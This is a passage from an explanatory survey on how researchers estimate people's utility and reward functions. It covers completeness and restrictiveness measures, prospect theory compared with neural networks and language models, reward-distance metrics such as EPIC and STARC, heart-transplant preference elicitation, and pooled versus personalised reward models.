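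| Rewording the question | Answers moved; estimate improved | No significant change in answers; estimate improved |

"Estimate improved" means that the learned reward function led to near-optimal play more often than the control group's did. Researchers can show the scores only when they already know the reward function, so this method mainly proves that people can be influenced. The other methods could work in practice, but their experiments had only nine or ten people per group.

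Training people to use summed reward made the estimates worse, even though their answers fitted the summed-reward model better. The researchers attribute this to the model's lack of identifiability, described earlier. When people moved to a second game, training them to use regret no longer had a clear effect on their answers. The calculation is harder, and they reported more trouble concentrating.

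Rewording the question takes much less effort. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people's answers towards summed reward, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question meant to make people consider the expected result moved their answers significantly towards regret. Researchers therefore need to test a question's effect before relying on it.

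The participants were again expressing a goal they had been given. People with vague preferences of their own might change those preferences as well as their answers. This repair also works only for new answers, so an analyst who has only a log of last year's journeys still has to work out what the commuter believed at the time.

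## How accurate are the estimates, and how can anyone tell?

Analysts can't observe the commuter's true utility function, so they judge accuracy indirectly, in the two ways described earlier. They check how well the estimate predicts choices that weren't used to make it, and they test the method in simulations where they know the true utility function.

### Completeness

Suppose an analyst predicts the probability that the commuter will take the train each morning and scores each prediction by its squared error, counting a train morning as 1 and a car morning as 0. Predicting 50% every time gives an error of 0.25, and the analyst's utility model averages 0.17. How good that is depends on the lowest possible error. If the commuter makes their usual choice on only 82% of mornings with the same prices and travel times, no model that uses only prices and times can average below about 0.15.

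Completeness is the share of the achievable improvement that a model captures:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) ÷ (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

The model achieves (0.25 − 0.17) ÷ (0.25 − 0.15), or 80%, of the reduction in error possible using price and time alone. A better formula for combining them could capture the other 20%. The analyst would need new information, such as the weather, to get the error below 0.15.

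Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed this measure in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019). They estimated the lowest achievable error by using the average response to each situation as the prediction, which works only if the data contain many responses to each situation. They tested how well cumulative prospect theory, a leading model of choice under risk, predicts certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people consider as good as a given lottery. The theory allows people to distort probabilities as well as value money unevenly. It was 95% complete, even though its mean squared error was 67.38. Most of the error came from people valuing the same lottery differently, which no model could have predicted from the lottery alone. When they tested models of how people imitate random sequences, the best was only 24% complete.

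A completeness score depends on the baseline, the lotteries and the information available to the model. It also includes any improvement from fitting the model's parameters to the data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) measures that improvement for prospect theory, with the midpoint between a lottery's two prizes as the baseline. The theory's completeness was 97% with parameters fitted to the data and 64% with parameters based on earlier studies, so about a third of the score came from fitting. The theory predicted worse than the midpoint when its parameters were drawn at random from the permitted range.

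### Restrictiveness and portability

Given enough mornings, a table listing how often the commuter takes the train at each combination of price and time would be almost fully complete. It would fit just as well if the commuter liked slow, expensive trains, so its good fit is no evidence that the commuter follows any particular rule. The table also doesn't contain a value of time. A formula with one weight for minutes and one for dollars would fit many imaginable commuters badly, so we learn something when it fits this one.

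Restrictiveness measures how much a model rules out. Researchers generate random rules for how people might respond, fit the model to each as closely as possible, and average the remaining errors. They divide that average by the baseline's average error on the same rules. If the model's average is 0.03 and the baseline's is 0.10, restrictiveness is 0.3. A score of 0 means the model can fit anything, and 1 means it fits random rules no better than the baseline does.

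Liang (2025) reports in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that a popular version of prospect theory scores only 0.28 for restrictiveness on lotteries with two prizes, meaning that it rules out few possible patterns of choice. Its high completeness there could therefore reflect flexibility. The theory rules out more when lotteries have more prizes, so a good fit to choices among those would be better evidence for it.

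The third measure, portability, is how well a model fitted in one setting predicts choices in another. For the commuter, an analyst could fit the weights to train and car journeys and use them to predict choices between a bus and a ferry. Liang describes a study by Andrews and colleagues that tested models of risky choice in this way. Flexible machine-learning methods predicted better than economic models within a setting, but worse across settings when the new setting involved different lotteries. People usually want a utility estimate for choices that nobody has observed yet, so portability is often the most relevant of the three measures.

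### Contests between theories and neural networks

Choices between gambles are the main test of predictive accuracy, because researchers can generate thousands of them and describe each one exactly. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes an open competition in which 20 teams predicted how often people would choose each gamble in 60 new problems. The winning entry combined machine learning with a psychological model called BEAST. Its predictions were about as accurate as using the average choice of 24 people to predict another person's choice. The equivalent number was 23 people for the second-placed entry, which was based on BEAST without machine learning, and 15 for the 16th-placed entry, the only one that used no behavioural theory.

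BEAST assumes that people respond mainly to a gamble's average payoff and to the chance that they will regret their choice. Like Centaur, it predicts choices without estimating anyone's utility function. On the competition's simpler problems, where people knew the probabilities and received no feedback, BEAST's predictions were as accurate as ones based on the choices of about 15 people, compared with about 7 for the best version of prospect theory. Someone who chose an estimator purely by how well it predicts would therefore have picked one that gives no utility function.

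The training data for the competition covered only 210 problems, which favoured theories over neural networks. In 2021, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues published a far larger experiment, with 9,831 problems, in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They trained neural networks under different constraints. One had to give each prize a utility and weight it by its stated probability, as in expected utility theory, but could learn any utility curve. Others had more freedom:

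| What the network could learn | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| A utility for each prize | 81.4% |
| Also a distorted weight for each probability, as in prospect theory | 82.3% |
| Any function of the two gambles | 84.8% |
| When to use each of two utility curves and two weighting curves | 84.2% |

The unconstrained network did better because it could let the value of one gamble depend on the other. If people value gambles this way, no single utility curve for money can fully explain their choices. The mixture in the last row predicted almost as well and is much easier to interpret. One of its utility curves gives losses more weight than gains, and one of its weighting curves exaggerates small probabilities, both familiar from prospect theory.

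The experiment ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 16 people answered each problem in the full dataset, according to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019). In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), Thomas, Straub and colleagues suspected that these people chose differently from laboratory participants. They trained one network on laboratory choices and others on the online choices, then tested each on both. The laboratory network's error was about five times as large on unseen online problems as on unseen laboratory ones. Networks trained on the much larger online dataset also did worse on laboratory choices.

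The difference between laboratory and online choices was clearest when one gamble dominated the other, meaning that it offered at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. In 95% of such problems, laboratory participants chose the better gamble between 84% and 100% of the time, and online participants between 62% and 97% of the time. Thomas and colleagues could explain much of this difference by assuming that 28% of the online participants guessed and that the rest chose less consistently than people in the laboratory, with log odds 62% as large. For example, if 95% of laboratory participants choose the better gamble, these assumptions imply that 86% of the online participants who don't guess choose it, and 76% of online participants overall. Adding the two assumptions to the laboratory network closed more than half of the gap between it and a network trained on the online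 data.

The guessing would also distort a utility estimate. Under the logit rule with β at 1, a 95% choice rate means that the better gamble has 2.9 more units of utility than the other, and a 76% rate means that it has 1.2 more. An analyst who applied the rule to the online choices without allowing for guessing would conclude that people cared less than half as much about the difference, and more data of the same kind would not correct this error.

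Whether models that use behavioural theory predict better than those that don't depends on the task. In the version of their competition paper published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) found that a hybrid of BEAST and machine learning predicted better than neural networks trained on extensive data, and that it remained accurate in experimental settings outside its training data. But *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) reports that machine-learning models without behavioural theory beat theory-driven ones when the lotteries were described in words instead of numbers.

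### Prospect theory against language models

*Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, November 2026) measures completeness and restrictiveness in a comparison that includes language models. It uses 4,459 certainty equivalents that 179 people gave for 25 lotteries. The baseline is each lottery's average payoff, and the benchmark for the best achievable prediction is TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to find patterns in tables of data.

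To measure restrictiveness, the researchers generated 100 artificial rules for valuing lotteries. Under each rule, a lottery's value lay between its two prizes and never fell when a prize or the chance of the larger prize increased. For each rule, the researchers fitted every method to 100 example lotteries and their values, then used it to predict the rule's values for new lotteries.

They tested prospect theory with two parameters and with three. The first parameter sets how much the utility curve for money bends, and the second sets how people distort probabilities. The three-parameter version adds one for how optimistic or pessimistic a person generally is about winning the larger prize. They also used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 in two ways. In one, it wrote a prediction program without running any code. In the other, it was an agent that could run code and test its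 ideas first.

| Method | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, two parameters | Close to Claude's | 0.584 |
| Prospect theory, three parameters | Nearly the same as with two | 0.123 |
| Claude without running code | 0.988 | 0.328 |
| Claude as an agent | 0.989 | 0.025 |
| TabPFN | 1 (the benchmark) | 0.014 |
| Automated choice of machine-learning model | 0.922 | 0.069 |
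| AIDE, a language-model system that searches for the best program | 0.742 | 0.044 |

Two-parameter prospect theory performs best overall. It predicts about as well as the most flexible methods, although it can fit far fewer patterns. Adding the third parameter made the theory much more flexible but barely improved its predictions. The last two methods also show that flexibility doesn't guarantee accuracy.

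Claude's scores are harder to interpret. A method can score high on restrictiveness because it assumes a lot or because it learns badly. When Claude did not run code, its restrictiveness rose from 0.167 with 50 examples to 0.389 with 200, and many of its programs used only some of the examples. When the researchers let it reason at length before answering, its restrictiveness fell to 0.087 and its completeness stayed at 0.988. Claude may also have seen the real lottery data in training, since they are public.

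On the real data, Claude always chose formulas from the family that includes prospect theory, with and without code. On the artificial rules, the agent chose a formula from this family only 10% of the time. A flexible method can therefore arrive at a simple utility model when the data support one.

### Simulated people and distances between rewards

In a simulation, the obvious way to score an estimate is to average its numerical gaps from the true utilities, but Skalse and Abate's objection to comparing weights applies here too. Suppose the commuter can take the train, the car or the 50-minute bus, and two estimators give these results:

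| | Train | Car | Bus | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | −4.2 | −4.7 | −5.6 | |
| Estimate A | −8.4 | −9.4 | −11.2 | 4.8 |
| Estimate B | −4.7 | −4.2 | −5.6 | 0.3 |

Estimate A's only error is that it doubles every utility, so an assistant using it would always book the right option, even though A looks much worse than estimate B. An assistant using B would book the car when the commuter would be better off on the train.

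One solution is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first removes potential shaping, the kind of change to rewards that cancels out over a journey. To do this, it adjusts the reward for each move by subtracting the average reward for moves from the current place and adding the discounted average for moves from the next place. If the commuter gains 2 on reaching the far end of the underpass and loses 2 on leaving it, the adjustment cancels both. EPIC then calculates the correlation between the two sets of adjusted rewards:

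distance = √((1 − correlation) ÷ 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. The choice between train, car and bus has only one step, so there is no shaping to remove. Estimate A has a correlation of 1 with the true utilities and a distance of 0. Estimate B has a correlation of 0.75 and a distance of 0.35.

EPIC is useful because researchers can calculate it without the slow step of training a policy on the learned reward. The 2020 paper proved that a small EPIC distance between two reward functions limits the regret from acting on one when the other is true. In its experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would perform, even in new environments.

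*STARC* (2023) argues that this limit on regret should be relative to how much the person could have gained or lost in their actual situation, rather than to the size of the rewards. For example, suppose the comparison covers the train, the car and a helicopter that the commuter could never board, and both functions assign the helicopter a value of −50. The helicopter then dominates the correlation, so estimate B's distance from the truth falls to about 0.01. But estimate B still ranks the worse of the commuter's two available options higher.

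EPIC can also make a harmless difference look important. In the earlier example, the commuter's feelings about the park gate average out to zero when it is locked one evening in five, so they don't affect the choice of route. EPIC doesn't account for how often the gate is locked, so it treats this commuter's rewards as different from those of someone who doesn't care about the gate. A large EPIC distance therefore doesn't show that acting on the estimate would lead to worse choices.

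STARC distances take account of where actions lead. To calculate one, a researcher first removes all differences between two reward functions that can't affect which policy is better in the given environment, including those from shaping and from feelings that average out. The researcher then rescales the functions to the same size and measures how far apart they are. Skalse and Abate used a distance of this kind in their work on misspecification. A small STARC distance limits the worst-case regret to a small share of what is at stake, and a large one guarantees that some policies would do badly. But the researcher has to know the environment, and a distance calculated for one environment may not apply in another.

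With real people, researchers can use these distances only to compare one estimate with another.

### A test on heart transplants

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used both stand-ins in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, a study of how to allocate donor hearts in the United States. They wanted a utility function that a computer could use to design a better allocation policy. Earlier studies had often asked people which of two patients should have priority. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked about the results of the whole system, since people may know what they want it to achieve without knowing which rule would achieve it.

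Each question showed two possible sets of results, and people could choose one or answer "too close to call". In one question, option B gained more years of life per donor heart than the other option (10.4 vs. 9.7), and more patients on the waiting list survived the year (67.4% vs. 53.5%). But a smaller share of patients from disadvantaged communities received a transplant (57.2% vs. 62.6%). The other three results were the overall transplant rate, the rate for patients who are biologically hard to match, and the distance each heart had to travel.

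The researchers assumed a linear utility function, which scales each of the six results from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the products. They proved that finding the best outcome for people with arbitrary preferences can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of results, so they needed some restriction on preferences.

One algorithm keeps track of all the weights that fit the answers so far, and at first chooses questions that cut through the middle of this set. If the set is still too large after 30 questions, it switches to a slower method that is guaranteed to converge. In tests on simulated people with known weights, random questions failed to reach the target accuracy within 250 questions. When the simulated people made errors, the algorithm's estimates had 30% less error than those of another algorithm that needed about as few questions.

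Then 26 people from academic communities completed the real survey, answering about 40 questions on average. Each also answered ten random validation questions that were not used in the estimate. The linear functions predicted 75.8% of these answers correctly, or 80.0% excluding the "too close to call" answers. The researchers report 91.2% as well, but this figure also counts a prediction as correct if the function rated the wrong option higher by no more than 0.1.

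These figures don't show how complete the linear functions are, because measuring completeness requires knowing the best achievable accuracy, which depends on how often people would give the same answer if asked again.

Thirteen participants had also explained some of their answers in writing, so the researchers could test whether a language model could use these explanations to make better predictions. The basic version was given a person's earlier answers and explanations. A second version was also given the linear function that the algorithm had estimated for that person. A third method used the linear function alone when its values for the two options differed by more than 0.1, and the second version's prediction otherwise.

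| Method | GPT-5.4 mini | Mistral 7B | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with answers and explanations | 64.6% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| The same, with the linear function added | 72.3% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Combined method | 74.6% | 77.7% | 77.7% |

For the same 13 people, the linear function alone scored 82.3%, higher than every alternative. The combined method differed from the linear function only on close decisions, where it used a language model in case that helped. It got between 6 and 10 more of the 130 answers wrong, so the language models must have handled the close decisions worse than the linear function did.

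The linear function beat the best language-model method by only 4 answers out of 130, which could easily be due to chance, and none of the three language models was among the strongest available. Still, the result suggests that written reasons are less useful for prediction than one might expect, at least once people have answered 40 well-chosen questions.

Finally, the researchers averaged everyone's weights and trained a policy to maximise the resulting function. The average weight was 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, and at most 0.12 for each of the others. In a simulation based on 2019 records, the new policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. These percentages measure how well each policy maximises the estimated function, so they can't show whether the estimate is right. A policy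 that gave each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life scored 92%, so large errors in the smaller weights might not matter much here.

### Good predictions with the wrong utilities

A model can also predict choices more accurately while estimating their causes less accurately. In a second test, Fudenberg, Gao and You simulated shoppers choosing between 24 products, fitted several models to the products' market shares, and tested how well each model predicted the effect of one product's price on another's sales. Mixed logit, which lets tastes vary between shoppers, predicted market shares better than ordinary logit did, with an error 14% as large as the baseline's, compared with 18% for ordinary logit. But its error for the price effects was 42% of the baseline's, compared with 27% for ordinary logit. With real shoppers, market shares alone would not have revealed that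 mixed logit predicted the price effects less accurately.

Peterson and colleagues' mixture model separates mistakes from preferences in one case, when one gamble dominates the other. It then does not use its utility curves and instead predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse gamble. But the researchers could add this exception only because they already knew that nobody should prefer a dominated gamble.

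Most mistakes are harder to recognise. Suppose someone considers a 50% chance of $100 exactly as good as $35 for certain. Two models fit this answer perfectly. Under expected utility theory, the first $35 must be worth as much to the person as the next $65. Under dual theory, every dollar is worth the same, and the person treats a 50% chance as if it were 35%.

Data on other lotteries could help to tell expected utility theory and dual theory apart, but even then, predictive accuracy is not a reliable way to choose between them. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) simulated people who followed expected utility theory, with some noise, and valued 50 lotteries. Choosing the model that better predicted held-out answers identified the right theory only 68% of the time. The two models had the same number of parameters, but dual theory was more flexible and could often fit the noisy data.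 Cueva's alternative method penalises each model according to the range of data it could have fitted. The penalty was 1.9 for expected utility and 5.1 for dual theory, and the method identified the right theory 99% of the time.

Even if we knew that the person weights probabilities as dual theory assumes, we would still need to decide whether the weighting is a mistake. Suppose an adviser can choose either $40 for certain or the 50% chance of $100 on the person's behalf. Both models correctly predict that the person would take the $40. If their utility for money explains their caution, the adviser should take the $40 too. But if every dollar is worth the same to them and they are misjudging the odds, the gamble is worth $50 to them, and the adviser should take it even though the person would have turned it down.

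## How well can an estimate fit one person?

Many of the estimates described so far pool data from different people, producing, for example, one set of weights for 25 taxi drivers or one reward model for everyone who compared answers. A pooled estimate isn't always an accurate average, and even an accurate average can describe an individual badly.

### What pooling does

Suppose a travel app can recommend a fast route with stairs (A) or a slower, step-free route (B). Seventy per cent of its users prefer A by 1 unit of utility. The other 30%, who have prams, suitcases or bad knees, prefer B by 4. On average, B is better by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 units.

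Under the logit rule with β at 1, the majority choose A 73% of the time and the minority 2%, so A gets about 52% of all choices. A logit model fitted to the pooled choices estimates A's utility as 0.07 above B's, and the app recommends the stairs to everyone. A would still get more than half of the choices if the minority preferred B by 400, because they can't choose B more than 100% of the time.

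Calling B better on average assumes that a unit of utility means the same for everyone, which choices alone can't show. If the minority prefer B by only 1 unit but have a β of 4, they make exactly the same choices, but A is better on average by 0.4.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) accepts this assumption and shows how pooling distorts the average. When the differences between options are normally distributed, the pooled weights are proportional to an average in which each person counts in proportion to p × (1 − p), averaged over the choices, where p is their probability of picking one of the two options. That product is largest for people who choose at random and close to zero for people who are nearly certain. In the choice between routes, it is 0.20 for the majority and 0.018 for the minority.

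For example, suppose half the users give speed a weight of 4 and ignore comfort, while the other half give comfort a weight of 1 and ignore speed. The average weights are 2 for speed and 0.5 for comfort, a ratio of 4. If speed and comfort vary independently between options, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single logit model fitted to all the users' choices gives a ratio of about 1.8.

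The sign estimator instead finds the utility function that matches as many of the recorded choices as possible. With enough data, it recovers the ratio of 4. It requires people's departures from the average to be symmetric, so that a departure in one direction is as common as an equal one in the other. The usual form of mixed logit, in which people's weights follow a normal distribution, meets this condition. When the condition holds, the majority always prefers the option with the higher average utility.

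The users choosing between stairs and a step-free route don't meet this condition. Relative to the average, 70% of them lean towards the stairs by 1.5 units and 30% lean towards the step-free route by 3.5. Most choices still favour the stairs, so the sign estimator would recommend them too. The estimator also recovers only the ratios between weights. The guaranteed bound on its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of choices, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data.

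Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each simulated person was to prefer one chatbot answer to another, fitted a utility function to each person's preferences, and used these functions to generate choices. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63° with the pooled logit model to 41° (90° would mean they were unrelated). It also reduced the share of pairs ranked differently from the true average from about 12% to 8%. The simulated people's preferences weren't exactly symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from the symmetry it assumes. But the preferences all came from one language model, and real people may differ from one another in other ways.

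### What a single policy can achieve

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, asked what a chatbot should maximise if it has to treat everyone the same. Choices don't reveal the zero point of anyone's rewards, so the chatbot's goal shouldn't depend on it, which rules out goals such as maximising the reward of the worst-off person. They proved that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards remain. The equally weighted average is the natural choice, but in general nobody can learn it from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

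They illustrate the problem with summaries of different lengths. These are the rewards for three equally common types of reader:

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other two. Pooled training therefore ranks it first, although the only readers who like it best barely care about length.

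In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each person gains from a shared policy compared with a random choice. If the travel app always recommends the step-free route, the majority lose 0.5 each and the minority gain 2 each, for an average gain of 0.25, the highest a single policy can achieve. Their method can also cap each person's loss. With a cap of 0.25, the app should recommend the step-free route 75% of the time, and the average gain falls to 0.125.

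If the app knew which route each user preferred, the average gain would be 0.95. In this example, personalisation would raise the average gain far more than a better way of averaging would.

### Borrowing strength from other people

Few people supply enough data for a reliable estimate based on their choices alone. Hierarchical models therefore treat everyone's weights as coming from one distribution. They estimate its centre and spread from the whole group, then adjust the estimate for each person using that person's choices. Mixed logit can also work this way.

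Suppose the average commuter values an hour at $20, and the true values have a standard deviation of $8 between commuters. A few choices by one commuter suggest $40 an hour, with a standard error of $16. The weight on the commuter's own estimate is

weight = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + squared standard error) = 64 ÷ (64 + 256) = 0.2

The combined estimate is 0.2 × $40 + 0.8 × $20 = $24. With 16 times as many choices, the standard error would fall to about $4 and the weight on the estimate from the person's own choices would rise to 0.8. If the estimate from those choices were still $40, the combined estimate would be $36.

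Moving an estimate towards the group average like this is called shrinkage. When the commuter's own estimate has a standard error of $16, the combined estimate has a typical error of about $7.20, compared with $8 for the group average. Using the commuter's first few choices is therefore only slightly more accurate than treating the commuter as average. Shrinkage also makes the estimate worse for some people, such as a commuter whose time really is worth $40.

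In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) applied the same formula to PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Raj fitted straight lines to convert a shared reward model's scores into ratings. With one line for all 1,394 raters, the typical error on new ratings was 25.5 points. It was 23.7 with a separate line for each rater and 23.3 when Raj shrank these lines towards the average.

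However, most of this gain comes from learning how generous each rater is. Fitting an upward-sloping line also doesn't change which of two answers scores higher. The model correctly predicted which answer people preferred 68% of the time, both with and without the personal adjustment.

### Personalised reward models

To predict that two people will prefer different answers, a reward model needs information about each of them. Some models take a user's earlier comparisons, or a written summary of them, as input. Others learn a list of numbers that describes each user. LoRe (Low-Rank Reward Modeling) learns a few reward functions that all users share, plus a set of weights for each user. One function might reward brevity and another step-by-step explanations, with weights of 80:20 for one user and 30:70 for another. For a new user, LoRe then has to learn only a few weights instead of a whole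 reward model.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) compares eight methods on four benchmarks. The paper's own method, also called PerSPL, learns from a user's labelled comparisons, predicts which answers from a large unlabelled collection the user would like, and then trains on its most confident predictions. MRM, another of the eight, learns a starting point that a few comparisons can quickly adapt to a new user. The table shows the percentage of preferences that the main methods predicted correctly on the two benchmarks with real users. "Known" users were part of the original training, and the models had to adapt to "new" users from a few examples.

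| Method | Reddit summaries, known users | Reddit summaries, new users | Chatbot Arena, known users | Chatbot Arena, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 64.5 | 64.6 | 80.3 | 76.9 |
| One model fitted to everyone | 64.4 | 65.2 | 80.3 | 78.1 |
| LoRe | 65.2 | 67.7 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| MRM | 70.0 | 69.6 | 80.7 | 77.2 |
| PerSPL | 70.9 | 70.3 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

On Chatbot Arena, PerSPL scored about 3 points higher than a single model fitted to everyone. On PersonalLLM, where the users are simulated, its lead was about 7 points (nearly 96% against 89%). The three widely used benchmarks in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) also have users with artificial preferences, so high scores on them may not carry over to real people.

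A personalised model can also beat a pooled one just by learning better what everyone likes. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* by splitting each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. On Community Alignment, a dataset of real people's preferences, their model was about 3 percentage points more accurate at predicting choices than a general reward model. Removing the personal parts changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so nearly all the gain came from the shared part. The personal parts didn't help even for users with at least 250 comparisons.

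The method can detect strong individual differences. When Eldagla and colleagues added artificial preferences to the PRISM data, with one group of users favouring what the other disliked, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Real differences may be weaker than these, or the model's features may not capture them. Eldagla and colleagues also found that a formatting error in LoRe's published code had made the rejected answers recognisable by their brackets and quotation marks. Correcting it lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

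Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a test in which the two answers differ mainly in how well they suit the user. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's personal criteria and one that avoided them. The scores below are ranges across three subject areas, for models that have since been superseded:

| Model | Correct answers |
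|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72–76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67–74% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65–71% |
| GPO, VPL, PAL and SynthesizeMe (personalised reward models) | 49–68% |

Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage because it wrote the answers. In the main test, the models didn't see the user's history, so they could beat chance only by recognising what people in general would want. Human raters judged the rejected answers slightly worse in general quality too. Adding the raw history to the prompt lowered accuracy. Training a separate model to turn the history into a list of criteria first worked better.

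How good a personalised answer seems also depends on who judges it. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained annotators agreed only moderately about which answers were good, and argues that the user should ideally be the judge. *UXBench Pro* (2026) finds that the apparent value of a user profile depends on whether the evaluator knows the user. Its results suggest that profiles help most when the best answer depends on the user and the conversation hasn't yet revealed enough about them.

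### Asking for the best of three

Knowing which tastes go together also helps to predict what one person likes. Someone who enjoys one *Spider-Man* film will probably enjoy the next. The correlated probit model represents these links by assuming that people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proved that the correlations can be recovered from the percentages of people who choose each option from a set of three, but not from a pair.

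Suppose a red train, a blue train and a car have the same average utility and the same spread across commuters. Every pair then splits 50:50, whatever the correlations. If the three utilities are independent, a third of commuters will choose each option when they can pick from all three. If everyone values the two trains almost equally, half will choose the car and a quarter will choose each train. (Several pairwise answers from the same person would also contain information about correlations, but pooled percentages lose it.)

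In tests on films, jokes and sushi, each model used a person's ranking of four items to predict which of two other items that person would prefer. The probit model trained on best-of-three choices was right 57–68% of the time, up to 5 percentage points more often than the same model trained on pairs. But it was at most 2 points better than an ordinary logit model, and usually no better.

The correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. Under the logit model, the best two kinds of sushi to offer were fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to many of the same people. The best-of-three model replaced fatty tuna with sea urchin, which is divisive but popular with people who care less for tuna. More people found their favourite on that menu.

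### Interviews and written descriptions

People may also differ in what they mean by a value. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes two studies. In one, 21 people taught a chatbot what they considered respectful behaviour in a game where characters pick apples in neighbouring orchards. In the other, nine people made decisions about unavoidable accidents involving self-driving cars.

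In the apple game, participants explained to a chatbot why the behaviour in several clips was or wasn't respectful. The chatbot suggested what their reasons might be, proposed other things to consider, and asked about clips it was unsure of. After about 16 minutes of conversation, a language model used the transcript to judge new clips on the participant's behalf.

Participants used 12 different features, such as staying in one's own orchard, to decide what was respectful, and only two of them used the same set. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful clips, so guessing scores 50%.

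| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model with the full conversation | 68% |
| Language model with only the first explanations | 59% |
| Neural network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% |

Blair and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two rows to reflection. But the full conversation also included more examples, so some of the improvement may come from more data. Reflection may have changed participants' definitions as well as clarifying them.

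*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) tested a Behavioral Specification, which is a written description of a person. Gulaya's software turned half of a person's autobiography into a document of about 5,000 words on how that person reasons. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 then used the document to predict how the person had responded to situations in the other half. Five language models scored the predictions from 1 to 5.

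Gulaya did this for 14 historical figures. For the nine that Claude knew least about, the specification raised the average score by 0.68 points, compared with 0.91 for the full text of the first half, which was about 25 times as long. Across all 14, the correct specification raised the score by 0.35, another person's specification chosen at random raised it by 0.15, and a deliberately mismatched one lowered it by 0.25. So the content mattered, but some of the benefit wasn't specific to the person.

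The scoring also rewarded the model for attempting an answer. A refusal scored 1, while a wrong prediction about the right person scored 2. Combined with a list of facts about the person, the specification reduced the share of answers that hedged or refused from 41% to 0.4%. Some of the higher scores may therefore come from more frequent guessing. Like the interview summaries described earlier, the specification is not a utility function.

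### What personalisation costs

Fitting an estimate to one person takes that person's time, and methods differ widely in how much. New users in the Chatbot Arena test supplied 12 comparisons each, while the people behind the simulated users in the sign-estimator test answered about 500 questions. Language models given some of those answers predicted the others with about 88% accuracy. Separate reward models for each person also require more computation and storage, though methods like LoRe reduce both by sharing most of the model between people.

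With little data, a flexible model can fit noise instead of preferences. On Community Alignment, LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons but predicted only 61% of new ones, while the general reward model predicted 64%. Eldagla and colleagues limited this problem by penalising large personal weights. Even so, adapting their model to new users with five comparisons each made it 1.2 percentage points less accurate than treating those users as average.

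Personalisation also requires records that link choices to a person, and an estimate can reveal things the person never chose to disclose. A strong preference for step-free routes may reveal a disability. Asking only for demographic details wouldn't replace these records. Raj tested whether six characteristics, including age, region and education, explained differences in how people rated answers. Only gender had a statistically significant effect, and it explained about 2% of the variation in one of the two personal adjustments.

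Gulaya proposes that people keep their own specification and give it to whichever AI system they use. They could then inspect it and correct its mistakes, but every system that received it would learn a great deal about how they think.

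## Can people understand and check an estimate?

Gulaya's proposal depends on people being able to find mistakes in an estimate of their own preferences. An interpretable estimate is one that people can read, predict and correct.

An estimate can have one of these properties without the others. A formula with 200 weights is open for anyone to read, but nobody can work out its rankings in their head. Most people could guess how a neural network trained to detect rude posts would rank two posts, though nobody can read its parameters. Developers can also correct such a network by changing its training data.

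### Additive utility and interactions

The commuter's utility function is additive, meaning it scores each attribute separately and adds the scores. This makes the trade-offs easy to read, but it assumes that what someone wants from one attribute doesn't depend on the others.

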